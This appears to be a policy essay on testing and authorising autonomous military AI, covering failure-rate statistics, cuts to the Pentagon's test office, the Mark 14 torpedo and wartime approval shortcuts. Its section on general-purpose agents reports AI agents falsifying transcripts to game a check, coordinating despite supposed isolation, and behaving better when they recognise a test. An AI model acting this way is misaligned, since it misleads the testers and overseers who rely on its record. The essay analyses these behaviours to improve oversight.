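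Testers can't cancel a programme, but DOT&E can delay one of the biggest by refusing to approve its test plan, because those programmes can't enter full production until they have completed operational testing. A bad result has less force, because the official in charge of the purchase can read DOT&E's report and still buy a weapon that performed poorly, though Congress will have the same report. DOT&E's report on the F-35 fighter, which the director signed in early 2024, informed the decision on full production but did not bind it.

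A cheap drone might never come under DOT&E's oversight. The directive would still require the service to test the drone, whichever purchasing route the service used, but the people judging the tests would work for the service that wanted it.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the drone has a fixed probability p of mislabelling an ambulance each time it sees one, and each sighting is independent. The chance that it labels one ambulance correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it labels n in a row correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ.

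Testers who have seen no failures in n trials can calculate how high the failure rate p could be before that result became surprising. By a common convention, a result is surprising if it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no failures, equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 30 trials without a failure, the bound is still almost 10 per cent.

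| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

These figures assume the drone makes no mistakes during testing. If it gets a single ambulance wrong, testers need about 4,740 trials to make the same 1-in-1,000 claim.

The true error rate may be far below the upper bound, since even a flawless drone would have a bound of nearly 10 per cent after 30 trials. But a drone bad enough to mislabel one ambulance in a hundred would still get through 30 trials without a mistake about 74 per cent of the time.

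By this measure, a contract that requires a drone to hit nine out of ten test vehicles sets a very low standard. A drone that hit exactly nine might, at the same level of confidence, miss as many as 39 per cent of vehicles in the long run.

Whether an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how many protected vehicles the drones will encounter. At that rate, a fleet that encountered 20,000 during a campaign would mislabel about 20. Patriot units had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft in 2003, so testers would have needed to rule out error rates near one in a million. That takes about three million trials without an error, which is more than anyone can fly. Claims about very rare failures therefore have to rest partly on simulation and engineering arguments, and on limits that reduce the damage when a failure occurs.

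Trials also provide evidence only about what they test. Three thousand flights past lorries show nothing about how a system treats ambulances, and 3,000 flights past ambulances in sunshine show little about how it treats them in fog. DOT&E recommends design of experiments, a method in which testers vary several conditions at once so that each flight helps to answer several questions. This makes good use of scarce flights, but 30 flights still provide much less evidence than 3,000.

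### Where the calculation breaks

The formula assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use, but military tests often don't. Among 26 system evaluations in fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Some ranges couldn't reproduce realistic conditions, some tested systems differed from the ones in the field, and some programmes had fielded equipment early without operational testing. The office often found that test plans covered too little of the operational environment, including the arctic and the tropics. If the valley drone flew all its trials over a desert, its clean record doesn't support any particular figure for flights over a snowy valley.

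Simulation can supply some of what a range lacks. A simulator let testers put the F-35 up against dense threats they couldn't have arranged in the open air. But a simulated flight is evidence about the real aircraft only to the extent that someone has checked the simulator against real flights, which is slow work. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same annual report, rival states are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated models of them. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two validated threat models to test against.

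An adapting enemy undermines the calculation more than bad weather does, because the enemy looks for the drone's weaknesses. Suppose a sheet of foil on the roof makes the software classify a lorry as an ambulance. Foil might appear in one trial in a thousand on the range. Once the enemy discovers the trick, it will put foil on every lorry, and the measured failure rate will no longer apply. The directive requires tests against such an enemy, but a team with two weeks to fool the drone will find fewer tricks than an army with two years and its own lives at stake.

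Trials may also not be independent. If testers run the software 3,000 times, but on 100 near-identical frames from each of 30 recorded drives, they may have little more evidence than 30 independent trials would give, and the bound goes back up to about 10 per cent. If a thousand drones in the field use the same software, their failures are not independent either, because whatever fools one is likely to fool the rest at the same time.

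The same mistake appears in claims about human approval. Suppose the software mislabels one ambulance in 100 and an operator misses one wrong label in ten. Multiplying the two gives the correct rate, 1 in 1,000, only if the operator misses labels no more often when the software has been fooled. An operator who sees only the label "lorry" on a screen will approve nearly every mistake, so the rate stays close to one in 100.

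Clean trials count only for the version tested, so an update can make the whole record obsolete. A supplier that released a new version every month would need about 100 trials a day to prove each one to the 1-in-1,000 standard. In practice, testers rerun a selection of trials and argue that the rest of the old evidence still applies because the change didn't affect it. That argument is reasonable for a new colour on the operator's map but weak for a retrained model, because teaching the model to recognise a new kind of lorry can also change how it responds to ambulances.

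### General-purpose models and agents

The drone's task at least has a right answer, because a vehicle either is an ambulance or isn't. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the Pentagon's developmental testing office, acknowledges that many AI components have become difficult to test comprehensively and that the methods and tools are still emerging. General-purpose models and the agents built on them are probably the hardest to test.

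When a commander orders an agent to stop a supply convoy, many plans are acceptable and many more are bad, so testers need experts to judge the results, and experts disagree. An automatic score is quicker, but the agent may learn to raise its score without doing what the commander wants. The test should also include convoys that the agent has no permitted way to stop. OpenAI's agents went wrong after they received impossible tasks, and a test in which every task has a solution would not show whether an agent can admit that it is unable to complete one.

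The wording of the order matters too. "Stop the convoy", "halt the convoy" and "make sure the convoy doesn't arrive" mean much the same to an officer, but a language model may plan differently for each. An order with five parts, each with four natural phrasings, has 1,024 versions. Running 1,024 tests would be a lot of work and would still give only one trial per version.

Testers also can't list everything an agent might do. A missile launcher can fire or hold fire, but an agent that has 20 tools and takes ten steps has about ten trillion possible sequences of tool calls, not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but testers can't know in advance which of the others are dangerous.

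Testers can more easily list what an agent must not be able to reach than predict every plan it might make. They can check whether its password gives it access to the neighbouring brigade's drones, and hire people to try to break through the access controls. These controls are much easier to examine than an agent's behaviour, and easier to fix when they fail. The tests can still miss weaknesses, since OpenAI had believed its agents were isolated from one another. Because those agents organised one another, testers should also run as many agents together as a headquarters would use.

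Unlike a conventional weapon, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The signs might include invented place names, a convoy that never does anything unexpected, or instructions that mention a score.

Trials provide less evidence about an agent's behaviour in real use if the agent can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Then only about 300 of 2,995 clean trials provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so the bound on its failure rate is about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, no number of trials can provide that evidence.

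The falsified transcripts at OpenAI show that this worry is more than theoretical, because the agents had changed their behaviour to suit a check that didn't exist. The transcripts don't show how differently the same agents would have acted with no score at stake. Military testers would most like to measure that difference, but the result for one model might not apply to the next.

A falsification rate like the 7 per cent that METR found is easy to detect if someone reads the transcripts. If the runs were independent, a tester who read 42 transcripts would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one falsification. Failures are harder to detect if they are rare or occur only when the agent detects no monitoring. To find those, testers can hide trials among the agent's ordinary work, use real data from past operations, and compare the agent's test record with its logs from the field.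 If the agent behaves worse in the field, the test was too easy to recognise.

### The testing office and its cuts

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in the field, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support within seven days (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

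The size of the cut depends on the starting count. The GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defence official gave a lower figure at the time, 82 civilians among 94 staff, in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). On either count, the office lost well over half its civilians. It had recovered to 45 civilian posts by January 2026.

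The list of programmes under DOT&E's oversight also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, some had ended or merged, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the remaining staff had more to do. Dividing the list by the authorised civilian posts in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives about two programmes per post before the order, almost six just after it, and about four in January.

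Staff told the GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped. Oversight was thinnest for the Pentagon's fastest purchases. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that in February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route.

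The cuts also removed the directorate that handled emerging technologies. Its acting head had co-sponsored *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024), a study of how to test the kind of system the Pentagon now wants in large numbers.

The Pentagon says it downsized its operational test office, DOT&E, to remove "redundancy in the defense acquisition system," as quoted in MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. This argument has some merit, because the services already run operational tests and DOT&E mostly checks their plans and results. The GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Hegseth made a broader argument in November 2025, when he said "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers may die for lack of an adequate drone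 if they have to wait three years for a perfect one.

Critics of the cut to the Pentagon's test office reply that its second look was needed because a service that has spent years asking for a weapon is a poor judge of its own test, even if its testers are honest. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior defence officials said the cut might speed up fielding but risked losing independent oversight. Two Democrats, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cut "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

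Members of the armed services committees complained in a letter of 12 August 2026 that the Pentagon had still produced no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They added that every unclassified annual report had disappeared from DOT&E's website by 31 July.

The critics have the stronger case. The Pentagon has not published a study showing which of the office's work was redundant, though some of it may well have been, and it had missed Congress's deadline for a report on the effects of the cuts. The critics haven't shown that a faulty weapon has reached troops because of the cuts, and the GAO found a higher risk rather than a confirmed case. The lack of a confirmed case is only weakly reassuring, because an office with fewer people looking for faults will find fewer of them.

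Funding has so far fallen more slowly than staffing. Congress provided $336.1 million for operational test and evaluation in fiscal 2026, only slightly less than the office spent from its account the year before. The Pentagon requested $112.4 million for fiscal 2027, a cut of two-thirds, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). That is about three cents of every $100 it requested for research, development and testing, not counting what programmes spend on their own testing.

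DOT&E's latest annual report, dated March 2026, covers weapons in general. The office found that four of the 11 systems it could assess were operationally effective, or 36 per cent, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. The drop may be due to chance, since a group of 11 would do at least this badly about one time in five if the long-run rate still held.

The discussion of AI in the report's overview and resources chapter is mostly about what testers lack. The Pentagon needs more people with expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It should also invest in simulated ranges that can run an autonomous system's real hardware and software under realistic conditions. The office wants better surveys of operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, which could show whether a person approving targets has time to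 think. It plans to study where recent staff reductions have left gaps in expertise.

### Standard methods and a test range

The White House's NSPM-11 ordered work on two of these shortages. It gave the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. It also called for a computing resources plan, due within 90 days, that would include an AI test range.

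Neither deadline required anything to become public. Two White House officials will review the methods, and the government will publish them only "where appropriate", at suitable levels of classification. The 90-day deadline applied only to the plan for the range. The range itself depends on Congress providing money, so an agency could meet the deadline without giving testers anywhere new to work.

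Standard test methods can build on existing work. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the engineers' stage of testing. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* reports that in fiscal 2024 the office finished addressing comments on a draft manual for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Directive 3000.09 makes the Pentagon's chief AI office responsible for issuing guidance on AI test practices. Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office on 18 November.

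Common testing methods would let two services compare their results for the same model. They could also do harm if suppliers trained their models to pass the tests, which is a good reason to publish the method but keep some test cases secret. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. Someone independent still has to apply the method, and the Pentagon has been cutting the office best placed to do so.

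In December 2025 the GAO suggested a way to test faster without giving up independence. It made 13 recommendations, including that programmes involve testers from the start and test in repeated small rounds. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of them, but according to the letter from members of Congress, it had carried out none by August 2026.

### What a pass permits

Suppose the valley drone completes 2,995 independent trials without mislabelling an ambulance, all flown with one version of the software, in summer daylight, over ground much like the valley. Officials could then reasonably let a unit use that version in the valley on summer days. They should still keep the map boundary and the timer, which limit the damage if the drone fails in a way that nobody tested.

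The pass doesn't cover use in a town, at night or with a new model. A commander may have good reasons to use the drone in those conditions anyway, but should know that doing so is an experiment. The approval should therefore state the tested conditions in terms that an operator can check. Engineers can build some of these limits into the drone, for instance by preventing it from launching after dark.

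Passing a test justifies less when the system is an agent. It might justify letting the agent draft convoy plans with the tools it had in the test, while a person carries out the plans the commander accepts. It wouldn't justify adding a tool that sends orders to drones, because the agent could then take sequences of actions that no trial included.

Monitoring in the field can then show whether the test underestimated the drone's error rate. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the drone would mislabel three or more of the first 500 ambulances it encountered only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so a unit that learned of three would have good reason to ground it. But monitoring depends on someone noticing the mistakes. When the drone destroys an ambulance that it classified as a lorry, its log records a destroyed lorry. Unless someone inspects the wreck or checks the footage, the error will not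 be counted, and the drone will appear to perform as well in the field as it did in testing.

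## How war shortens the process

Testing takes time, and in a war soldiers may die while testers collect results. Officials who approve weapons therefore face different pressures than in peacetime, and the rules let them shorten or skip several steps.

### Who gets the blame for delay

Suppose enemy drones are killing soldiers at a base, and an official can approve a new interceptor today or hold it for another month of review. If the official waits and another soldier dies, everyone at the base will know who held the interceptor back. If the official approves a faulty interceptor, the fault may not appear for months, and then perhaps at a different base. Investigators may then blame the operator or enemy jamming before they consider the skipped review.

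Uneven blame can lead even a conscientious official to skip a safety review that would save lives. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new interceptor has a fault that would eventually kill 40 people, and an extra month of review would reveal half of such faults. On average the review saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 lives, so it is worth doing if fewer than two soldiers would die for lack of the interceptor during the delay. But an official who expects blame for every death during the delay, and for only a quarter of the deaths from a missed fault, would see the review as saving only 0.5 lives. Skipping it would then look right whenever the delay was expected to cause more than 0.5 deaths.

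In peacetime, officials are usually under pressure to make the process longer. They may ask for more tests than they need because an interceptor that hit an airliner would end careers, while nobody can point to a person who died because an interceptor was delivered late. Wartime pressure partly corrects this bias, so a faster process isn't always worse.

An office that built a weapon has further reasons to resist reports of defects. Its engineers have seen the weapon pass their own tests, and users cause many of the problems reported from the field. Admitting a defect may also mean stopping production when stocks are short.

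### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the newest torpedo on American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for it, and built and tested it at the bureau's torpedo station in Newport, Rhode Island. Its secret Mark 6 exploder could set off the warhead when the torpedo struck a hull or when it passed underneath a ship and detected a change in the magnetic field.

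On 8 May 1926, a torpedo with the new magnetic exploder sank an old submarine on the first shot, according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the bureau's official history. A hobby database, WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo [31415]*, gives a later date that month and two shots, one of which passed under the target without exploding. On either account, the bureau ran no more destructive tests of the exploder before the war. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, even one success in one trial is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent.

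Cox (2017), then director of the Navy's history command, writes in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* that the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war. A torpedo cost about $160,000 in 2017 dollars, and the Naval Undersea Museum notes that the Navy also feared using up its small stock. The bureau made matters worse by keeping the exploder's existence secret from the fleet until 1941.

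The Mark 14 had three main defects:

- It ran about ten feet too deep. The warhead was heavier than the practice head that testers used, and the depth control misread the water pressure because of where it sat in the torpedo.
- The magnetic exploder often went off before the torpedo reached the ship.
- The contact exploder often failed when the torpedo hit. A square hit jammed the firing pin against its guides, so the best-aimed shots were the likeliest to fail.

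Newport's engineers missed the first defect because their depth recorder misread the pressure by the same amount as the torpedo's own depth gauge. The two instruments agreed, so the engineers trusted both. In fleet exercises, crews set torpedoes to pass under the target to avoid damaging either one, and nobody checked how far under they went. The bureau had a warning in 1938, when half of a destroyer command's torpedoes failed in practice off California and many came up covered in mud from the seabed, 90 feet down. The officer it sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud.

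Each defect also hid the next. When a torpedo ran far below a ship, its exploder had little chance to work, so crews couldn't tell that the exploder was faulty too. And while the magnetic exploder was going off early, few torpedoes reached a hull, so the firing pin was rarely tested.

The torpedo failures began at once. On 24 December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets, and all of them missed. As Cox recounts, the bureau blamed the submarine captains, and the Navy relieved some of them of command.

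In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines in the Southwest Pacific, had torpedoes fired through a fishing net off Albany, Australia. The holes were 11 to 15 feet deeper than intended. According to the Naval Submarine League, an association that promotes submarines, Lockwood risked his career by running this test without the approval of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. The bureau disputed his results on technical grounds. He repeated the test, and on 1 August, almost eight months into the war, the bureau confirmed that the torpedoes ran ten feet too deep. Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes before the net tests.

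The magnetic exploder took longer. Submarine crews thought about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau estimated no more than 2 per cent. An early explosion can look like a hit through a periscope, so neither figure is reliable. Most captains who suspected the exploder asked permission to disconnect it, and the Navy refused. Some disconnected it anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. The refusal therefore made the Navy's records less accurate.

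In April 1943 the bureau advised disconnecting the magnetic feature for shallow shots, but continued to propose ways to keep it in use. On 24 June Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to disconnect the feature altogether (the bureau's history dates the order a month later). The next day the bureau asked him why. Submarines in the Southwest Pacific, outside his command, kept using the feature until the spring of 1944. Their commander, Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, had been a torpedo design officer, and he feared that the Navy would abandon the idea for the rest of the war if he gave in.

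With the magnetic feature off, the third defect became obvious. In July 1943 the *Tinosa* crippled a huge Japanese tanker, then fired torpedo after torpedo into it without an explosion. Lockwood had torpedoes fired at a Hawaiian cliff and ten dummy warheads dropped 90 feet onto a steel plate. Seven of the ten failed to detonate. A workshop on a submarine tender made modified firing pins. The first submarine to carry them on every torpedo left Pearl Harbor on 30 September, about ten weeks after the *Tinosa*'s attack and nearly 22 months after the United States entered the war.

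The Bureau of Ordnance was running its own tests in Chesapeake Bay while submariners were investigating the firing pin. It reached the same diagnosis and adopted their lighter pin. It had also received misleading figures from the Pearl Harbor submarine command, whose mid-1943 report listed only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots. The historian Clay Blair, whom Zimmerman (2013) quotes, was too harsh about the firing pin when he wrote that submariners had found and fixed each defect "always over the stubborn opposition of the Bureau of Ordnance". The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* goes further and argues that new information will require substantially rewriting the standard history.

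The bureau's conduct in the first eight months is harder to defend. Testing how deep the torpedoes ran took a net and a few torpedoes, and the bureau had a whole torpedo station. An article in the Naval Submarine League's archive rightly blames the bureau for refusing to check the complaints quickly, not for the faults in a fairly new weapon. Even the bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, came to agree. He told the Newport station that the failures discredited both the station and the bureau, and ordered that no torpedo device become standard until testers had tried it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

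The Mark 14 torpedo is good evidence for the part of the joke about governments building machines badly. But Japan's navy fired live torpedoes at real ships before the war, and its torpedoes were reliable, so the lack of realistic testing explains the Mark 14's failures better than government ownership does. The Mark 14 is poor evidence for the claim that nobody is in charge, because one bureau controlled the design, the tests and the response to complaints, and submariners had to go around it.

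Some captains lost their commands partly because of the torpedoes, although Cox accepts that some deserved to. The bureau's officials suffered little more than rebukes in the accounts that survive, so the claim that nobody is punished largely holds for them but not for the captains. The Mark 14 mostly failed by doing less than it was meant to, rather than more. It sometimes ran in a circle, but no Mark 14 is known to have sunk the submarine that fired it.

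### The legal shortcuts

A modern Mark 14 torpedo that could choose its own targets would normally need approval through a senior review. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy defense secretary waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Only the under secretaries and the vice chairman who carry out the reviews may request a waiver, so a service has to persuade one of them that the review should be skipped.

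The waiver covers the two rounds of approval, including the reviewers' checks. The service must still test the weapon realistically, train its operators and obtain a legal review. Commanders must still follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and use the weapon in line with its testing.

However, the waiver means that no senior official outside the service has to confirm that the tests were good enough. It also removes the reviewers' duty to check that someone is monitoring changes in the weapon's data and use. The remaining testing rules call for monitoring changes in its design and surroundings. Those rules would cover moving the valley drone to a town, but they might not cover giving it a new kind of target in the same valley.

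The directive doesn't define "urgent military need", limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to do the review later. A drone deployed in an emergency could stay in service for years without a senior review.

Commanders can also report an urgent operational need, which moves a purchase into a faster process meant to deliver equipment within about two years. This speeds up purchasing but does not replace the waiver or the tests.

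An interim approval lets troops use a system for a limited time or under certain conditions while officials finish the paperwork. It is the easiest of these shortcuts to defend because it can expire. The interim period works as a longer and more realistic test if officials renew the approval only after reading reports from the field, but automatic renewal amounts to permanent approval based on less evidence.

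### The counter-drone memorandum

Defense Secretary Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 makes wide use of interim approvals. It concerns equipment for detecting and stopping drones, mainly over American bases and critical infrastructure. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the memorandum requires officials to treat any delay in handling a counter-drone request as an operational risk.

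ExecutiveGov lists the other main rules. Every step that can hold up an approval must have a responsible owner, a deadline and a way to escalate disputes. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office. Officials must also use tests and approvals from other services and agencies when commanders face the same threat.

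Requiring officials to put a refusal in writing is useful because they must name the danger, and investigators can find out after an accident who gave a warning. But the published accounts don't describe a requirement that officials who approve a request sign for the risks. An unsure official can avoid writing an explanation, and getting a call from the secretary's office, by approving the request.

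The memorandum keeps some limits. Interim approvals depend on tests that show low or manageable risk. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says that the rules for using these systems in operations haven't changed and that the memorandum doesn't authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety. Legal reviews are due "generally within 10 days", so a hard case can take longer.

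The announcement also limits the ban on repeated safety reviews to systems whose configuration and use are both unchanged. A service could reasonably argue that a retrained model is a new configuration, which would allow a second review without first proving that the risk had changed.

Reusing another service's results is sensible when the conditions match, but the same threat can appear in very different places. A jammer that harms nobody at a desert base might interfere with the radios at an airport near a city. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. An interceptor that selects its own targets would face a worse version of that problem over the United States, where almost everything in the air is friendly.

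Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent reports that it tells officials to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". According to a footnote, the correction removes references to a deputy general counsel for the programmes that include the task force. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The corrected copy also drops a sentence assigning the deputy general counsel to help coordinate a "fielding review".

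The correction was removing the lawyer named in that sentence anyway, so the deletion doesn't prove that the Pentagon has dropped the review. The new route for legal reviews deserves more attention. The task force's job is to get counter-drone equipment into use, and its spokesman told Vincent that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". Its legal adviser may be independent, but will work among colleagues who want the equipment approved.

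### Project Agincourt

Two days after signing the counter-drone memorandum, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. He named it after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army. The longbows are compared to cheap drones that beat expensive older weapons.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the schedule that the project's leaders set on 30 November. They are to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December, send President Trump their choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and have the command ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to work with industry to quickly build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems.

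Hegseth wants the command to have some of the powers of a military service, including its own budget and purchasing authority, as Special Operations Command has. According to National Law Review, the president could create the command under existing law and notify Congress afterwards, but these extra powers may need legislation. Vincent, however, reports that creating the command itself requires Congress to act. Under the November memorandum, if Congress passes nothing, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress would then lose an opportunity to attach conditions, although it would still control the money.

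The Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command and give it authority over operational testing. The command would then test weapons that it also wanted to use, much as the Bureau of Ordnance judged its own torpedoes. The bureau's engineers, however, worked ashore, far from the submarines, whereas the command would include people who operate the drones. These operators would have every reason to complain about a weapon that didn't work, but less reason to reject one that worked well for them and endangered somebody else.

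So far the project's leaders have said much more about speed and cost than about safeguards. The mission statement that Vincent quotes includes the phrase "winning the cost exchange" but doesn't mention unintended engagements. This omission doesn't show much, since the memorandum is one page long and mostly a list of dates. Directive 3000.09 applies to combatant commands, so the new command would have to follow it. But if the command will have its own testers, somebody should decide before October 2027 who can overrule them.

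### Which shortcuts keep the feedback

People also die when approval is slow. Specialists had corrected Patriot's timing error before the Dhahran attack in 1991, but they needed someone to treat the correction as urgent. In 1943, submariners had a working firing pin ten weeks after the *Tinosa*'s attack because they could design, test and install it near the front. If they had been made to wait for a full peacetime trial, more crews would have gone out with dud torpedoes.

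Ukraine's Delta software is a more recent example. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande trace it to 2016, when volunteers drew a digital map to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. Developers added tools as front-line units needed them, including ones to keep drones out of one another's way, tell friend from foe and analyse live video. Delta now connects some 400 types of drones. The American approach, which starts with a grand plan and takes years to get software to users, has produced several overlapping systems.

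Delta's history shows that soldiers' reports can improve software faster than a long specification could. CSIS gives no figures on how often Delta leads anyone to attack the wrong target. Delta's mistakes are also often easier to correct than a weapon's. A soldier who sees a friendly unit in the wrong place on the map can report it, but nobody can undo a missile strike.

CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because rivals learn from every engagement. That is right, but an army learns only if people record what went wrong and others can act on it. An army keeps this feedback when it sends a few drones to one unit, with engineers nearby and an approval that expires in three months. Sharing test results between services also helps, and the counter-drone task force is to keep a store of technical data and hazard assessments that all of them can use. An army loses much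 of the feedback when it relies on a waiver from a senior official with no end date, or on a rule that records every refusal but no approvals. Punishing people who report problems is even worse, as the captains' exaggerated reports showed.

Even good feedback from users will miss some faults. A submarine crew was almost certain to notice when its torpedoes didn't explode, because the failure put the crew in danger. A drone operator may never learn that an ambulance was mislabelled, and the mistake doesn't hurt the operator. Units would therefore also need to hear from people outside the military. Delta already takes in civilians' reports through chatbots, and a similar channel could let a hospital tell the army that a vehicle labelled as a lorry was its ambulance.

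## Command authority and human approval in use

Once troops have a weapon, commanders decide what it may attack. They receive this authority through the chain of command, and software now does part of the work at several points in that chain.

### From the president to the launch

Suppose the drone in the valley belongs to an American brigade in a large war. The president authorises the campaign and sets its limits, such as a border that no strike may cross. The order goes to the defense secretary and then to the combatant commander, who leads American forces in the region. That commander's staff break the campaign into tasks and eventually assign the valley to the brigade.

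For a planned strike, analysts propose a target and collect evidence that it is military, planners estimate how many civilians the strike might harm, a lawyer advises, and an officer decides whether to approve the target. If a convoy turns up unexpectedly, the same questions need answers within minutes. How senior the officer must be usually depends on the stakes. A brigade commander might be able to approve an attack on lorries in an empty valley but have to ask a general about lorries parked beside a clinic.

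Rules of engagement narrow what the law would allow. The law permits attacks on the enemy's military vehicles, but the rules might forbid any strike within 500 metres of a clinic, or require two independent sources to confirm each target. Commanders can usually make these rules stricter for their own troops, but they need permission from above to loosen them. Troops can generally defend themselves without asking anyone, and that exception can be wide. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 believed it was defending itself.

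A commander can let a deputy approve targets, with conditions, but remains responsible for what the deputy approves. Similarly, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and follow the rules of engagement. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for using AI lawfully lies with "the human operator and the chain of command, not within the software itself".

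However, a drone is a poor substitute for a deputy. A deputy sent to attack lorries who finds a wedding party on the road can call back and ask whether the commander still wants the attack. A drone will request confirmation only if somebody foresaw the problem and wrote a rule for it, so the commander has to think through in advance what a deputy could work out on the spot.

Software now helps with most steps between the campaign plan and the launch. It can search surveillance pictures, propose targets, rank them, suggest which aircraft or missile should attack each one, and assess the damage afterwards. In these jobs it recommends and a person decides. The drone in the valley goes further, choosing which vehicles to hit and acting on that choice.

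If software ranks 300 proposed targets and an officer has time to look at only 50, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 250. It also determines what the officer sees first, so a milk tanker that the software has mistaken for a missile launcher will go to the top of the list.

### Turning an order into settings

The commander orders an attack on enemy supply vehicles in a marked stretch of the valley between two and three o'clock. Someone has to turn each part of the order into something a machine can measure.

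The area becomes a boundary on a digital map. Whoever draws it must decide whether it limits where the drone may fly, where its target may be, or where fragments from the explosion may land, since a drone inside the line can hit a lorry outside it. The drone also has to measure its own position accurately. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals could make it record a position in the valley when it is over the next town.

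The time limit needs the same care. If the rule covers only the start of an attack, a drone that begins its dive a few seconds before three o'clock will strike after the permission has expired.

"Enemy supply vehicles" is the hardest part to translate into settings, because a camera can't show who owns a lorry. The drone's setting is only a list of vehicle types and a confidence threshold, so the commander has to assume that every lorry in the valley during that hour belongs to the enemy. Some rules of engagement can't be translated into settings at all. For example, a rule that lets soldiers fire on people who show hostile intent depends on judging what those people are about to do.

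The drone also needs an instruction for when its radio link fails. It could fly home, circle until the link returns, or carry on with its last orders. Carrying on keeps the drone useful against an enemy who jams radios, but if a ceasefire begins at twenty to three while the link is down, nobody can order the drone to stop. A commander who chooses this setting needs to be as sure that the order will be right at the end of the hour as at the beginning, and might sensibly limit the order to ten minutes instead.

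Someone must also be able to stop an attack that has begun. A stop command needs a working link to the weapon, and it will arrive too late if sent near the end of the weapon's dive. The unit has to decide who may give the command. If only the operator can, a neighbouring unit that sees its own lorries being targeted must find the operator first.

If a weapon can't stay within such limits, Directive 3000.09 requires it to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A drone still chasing a lorry at three o'clock would therefore have to break off or get further input from its operator. If the enemy is jamming its radio, it has to break off.

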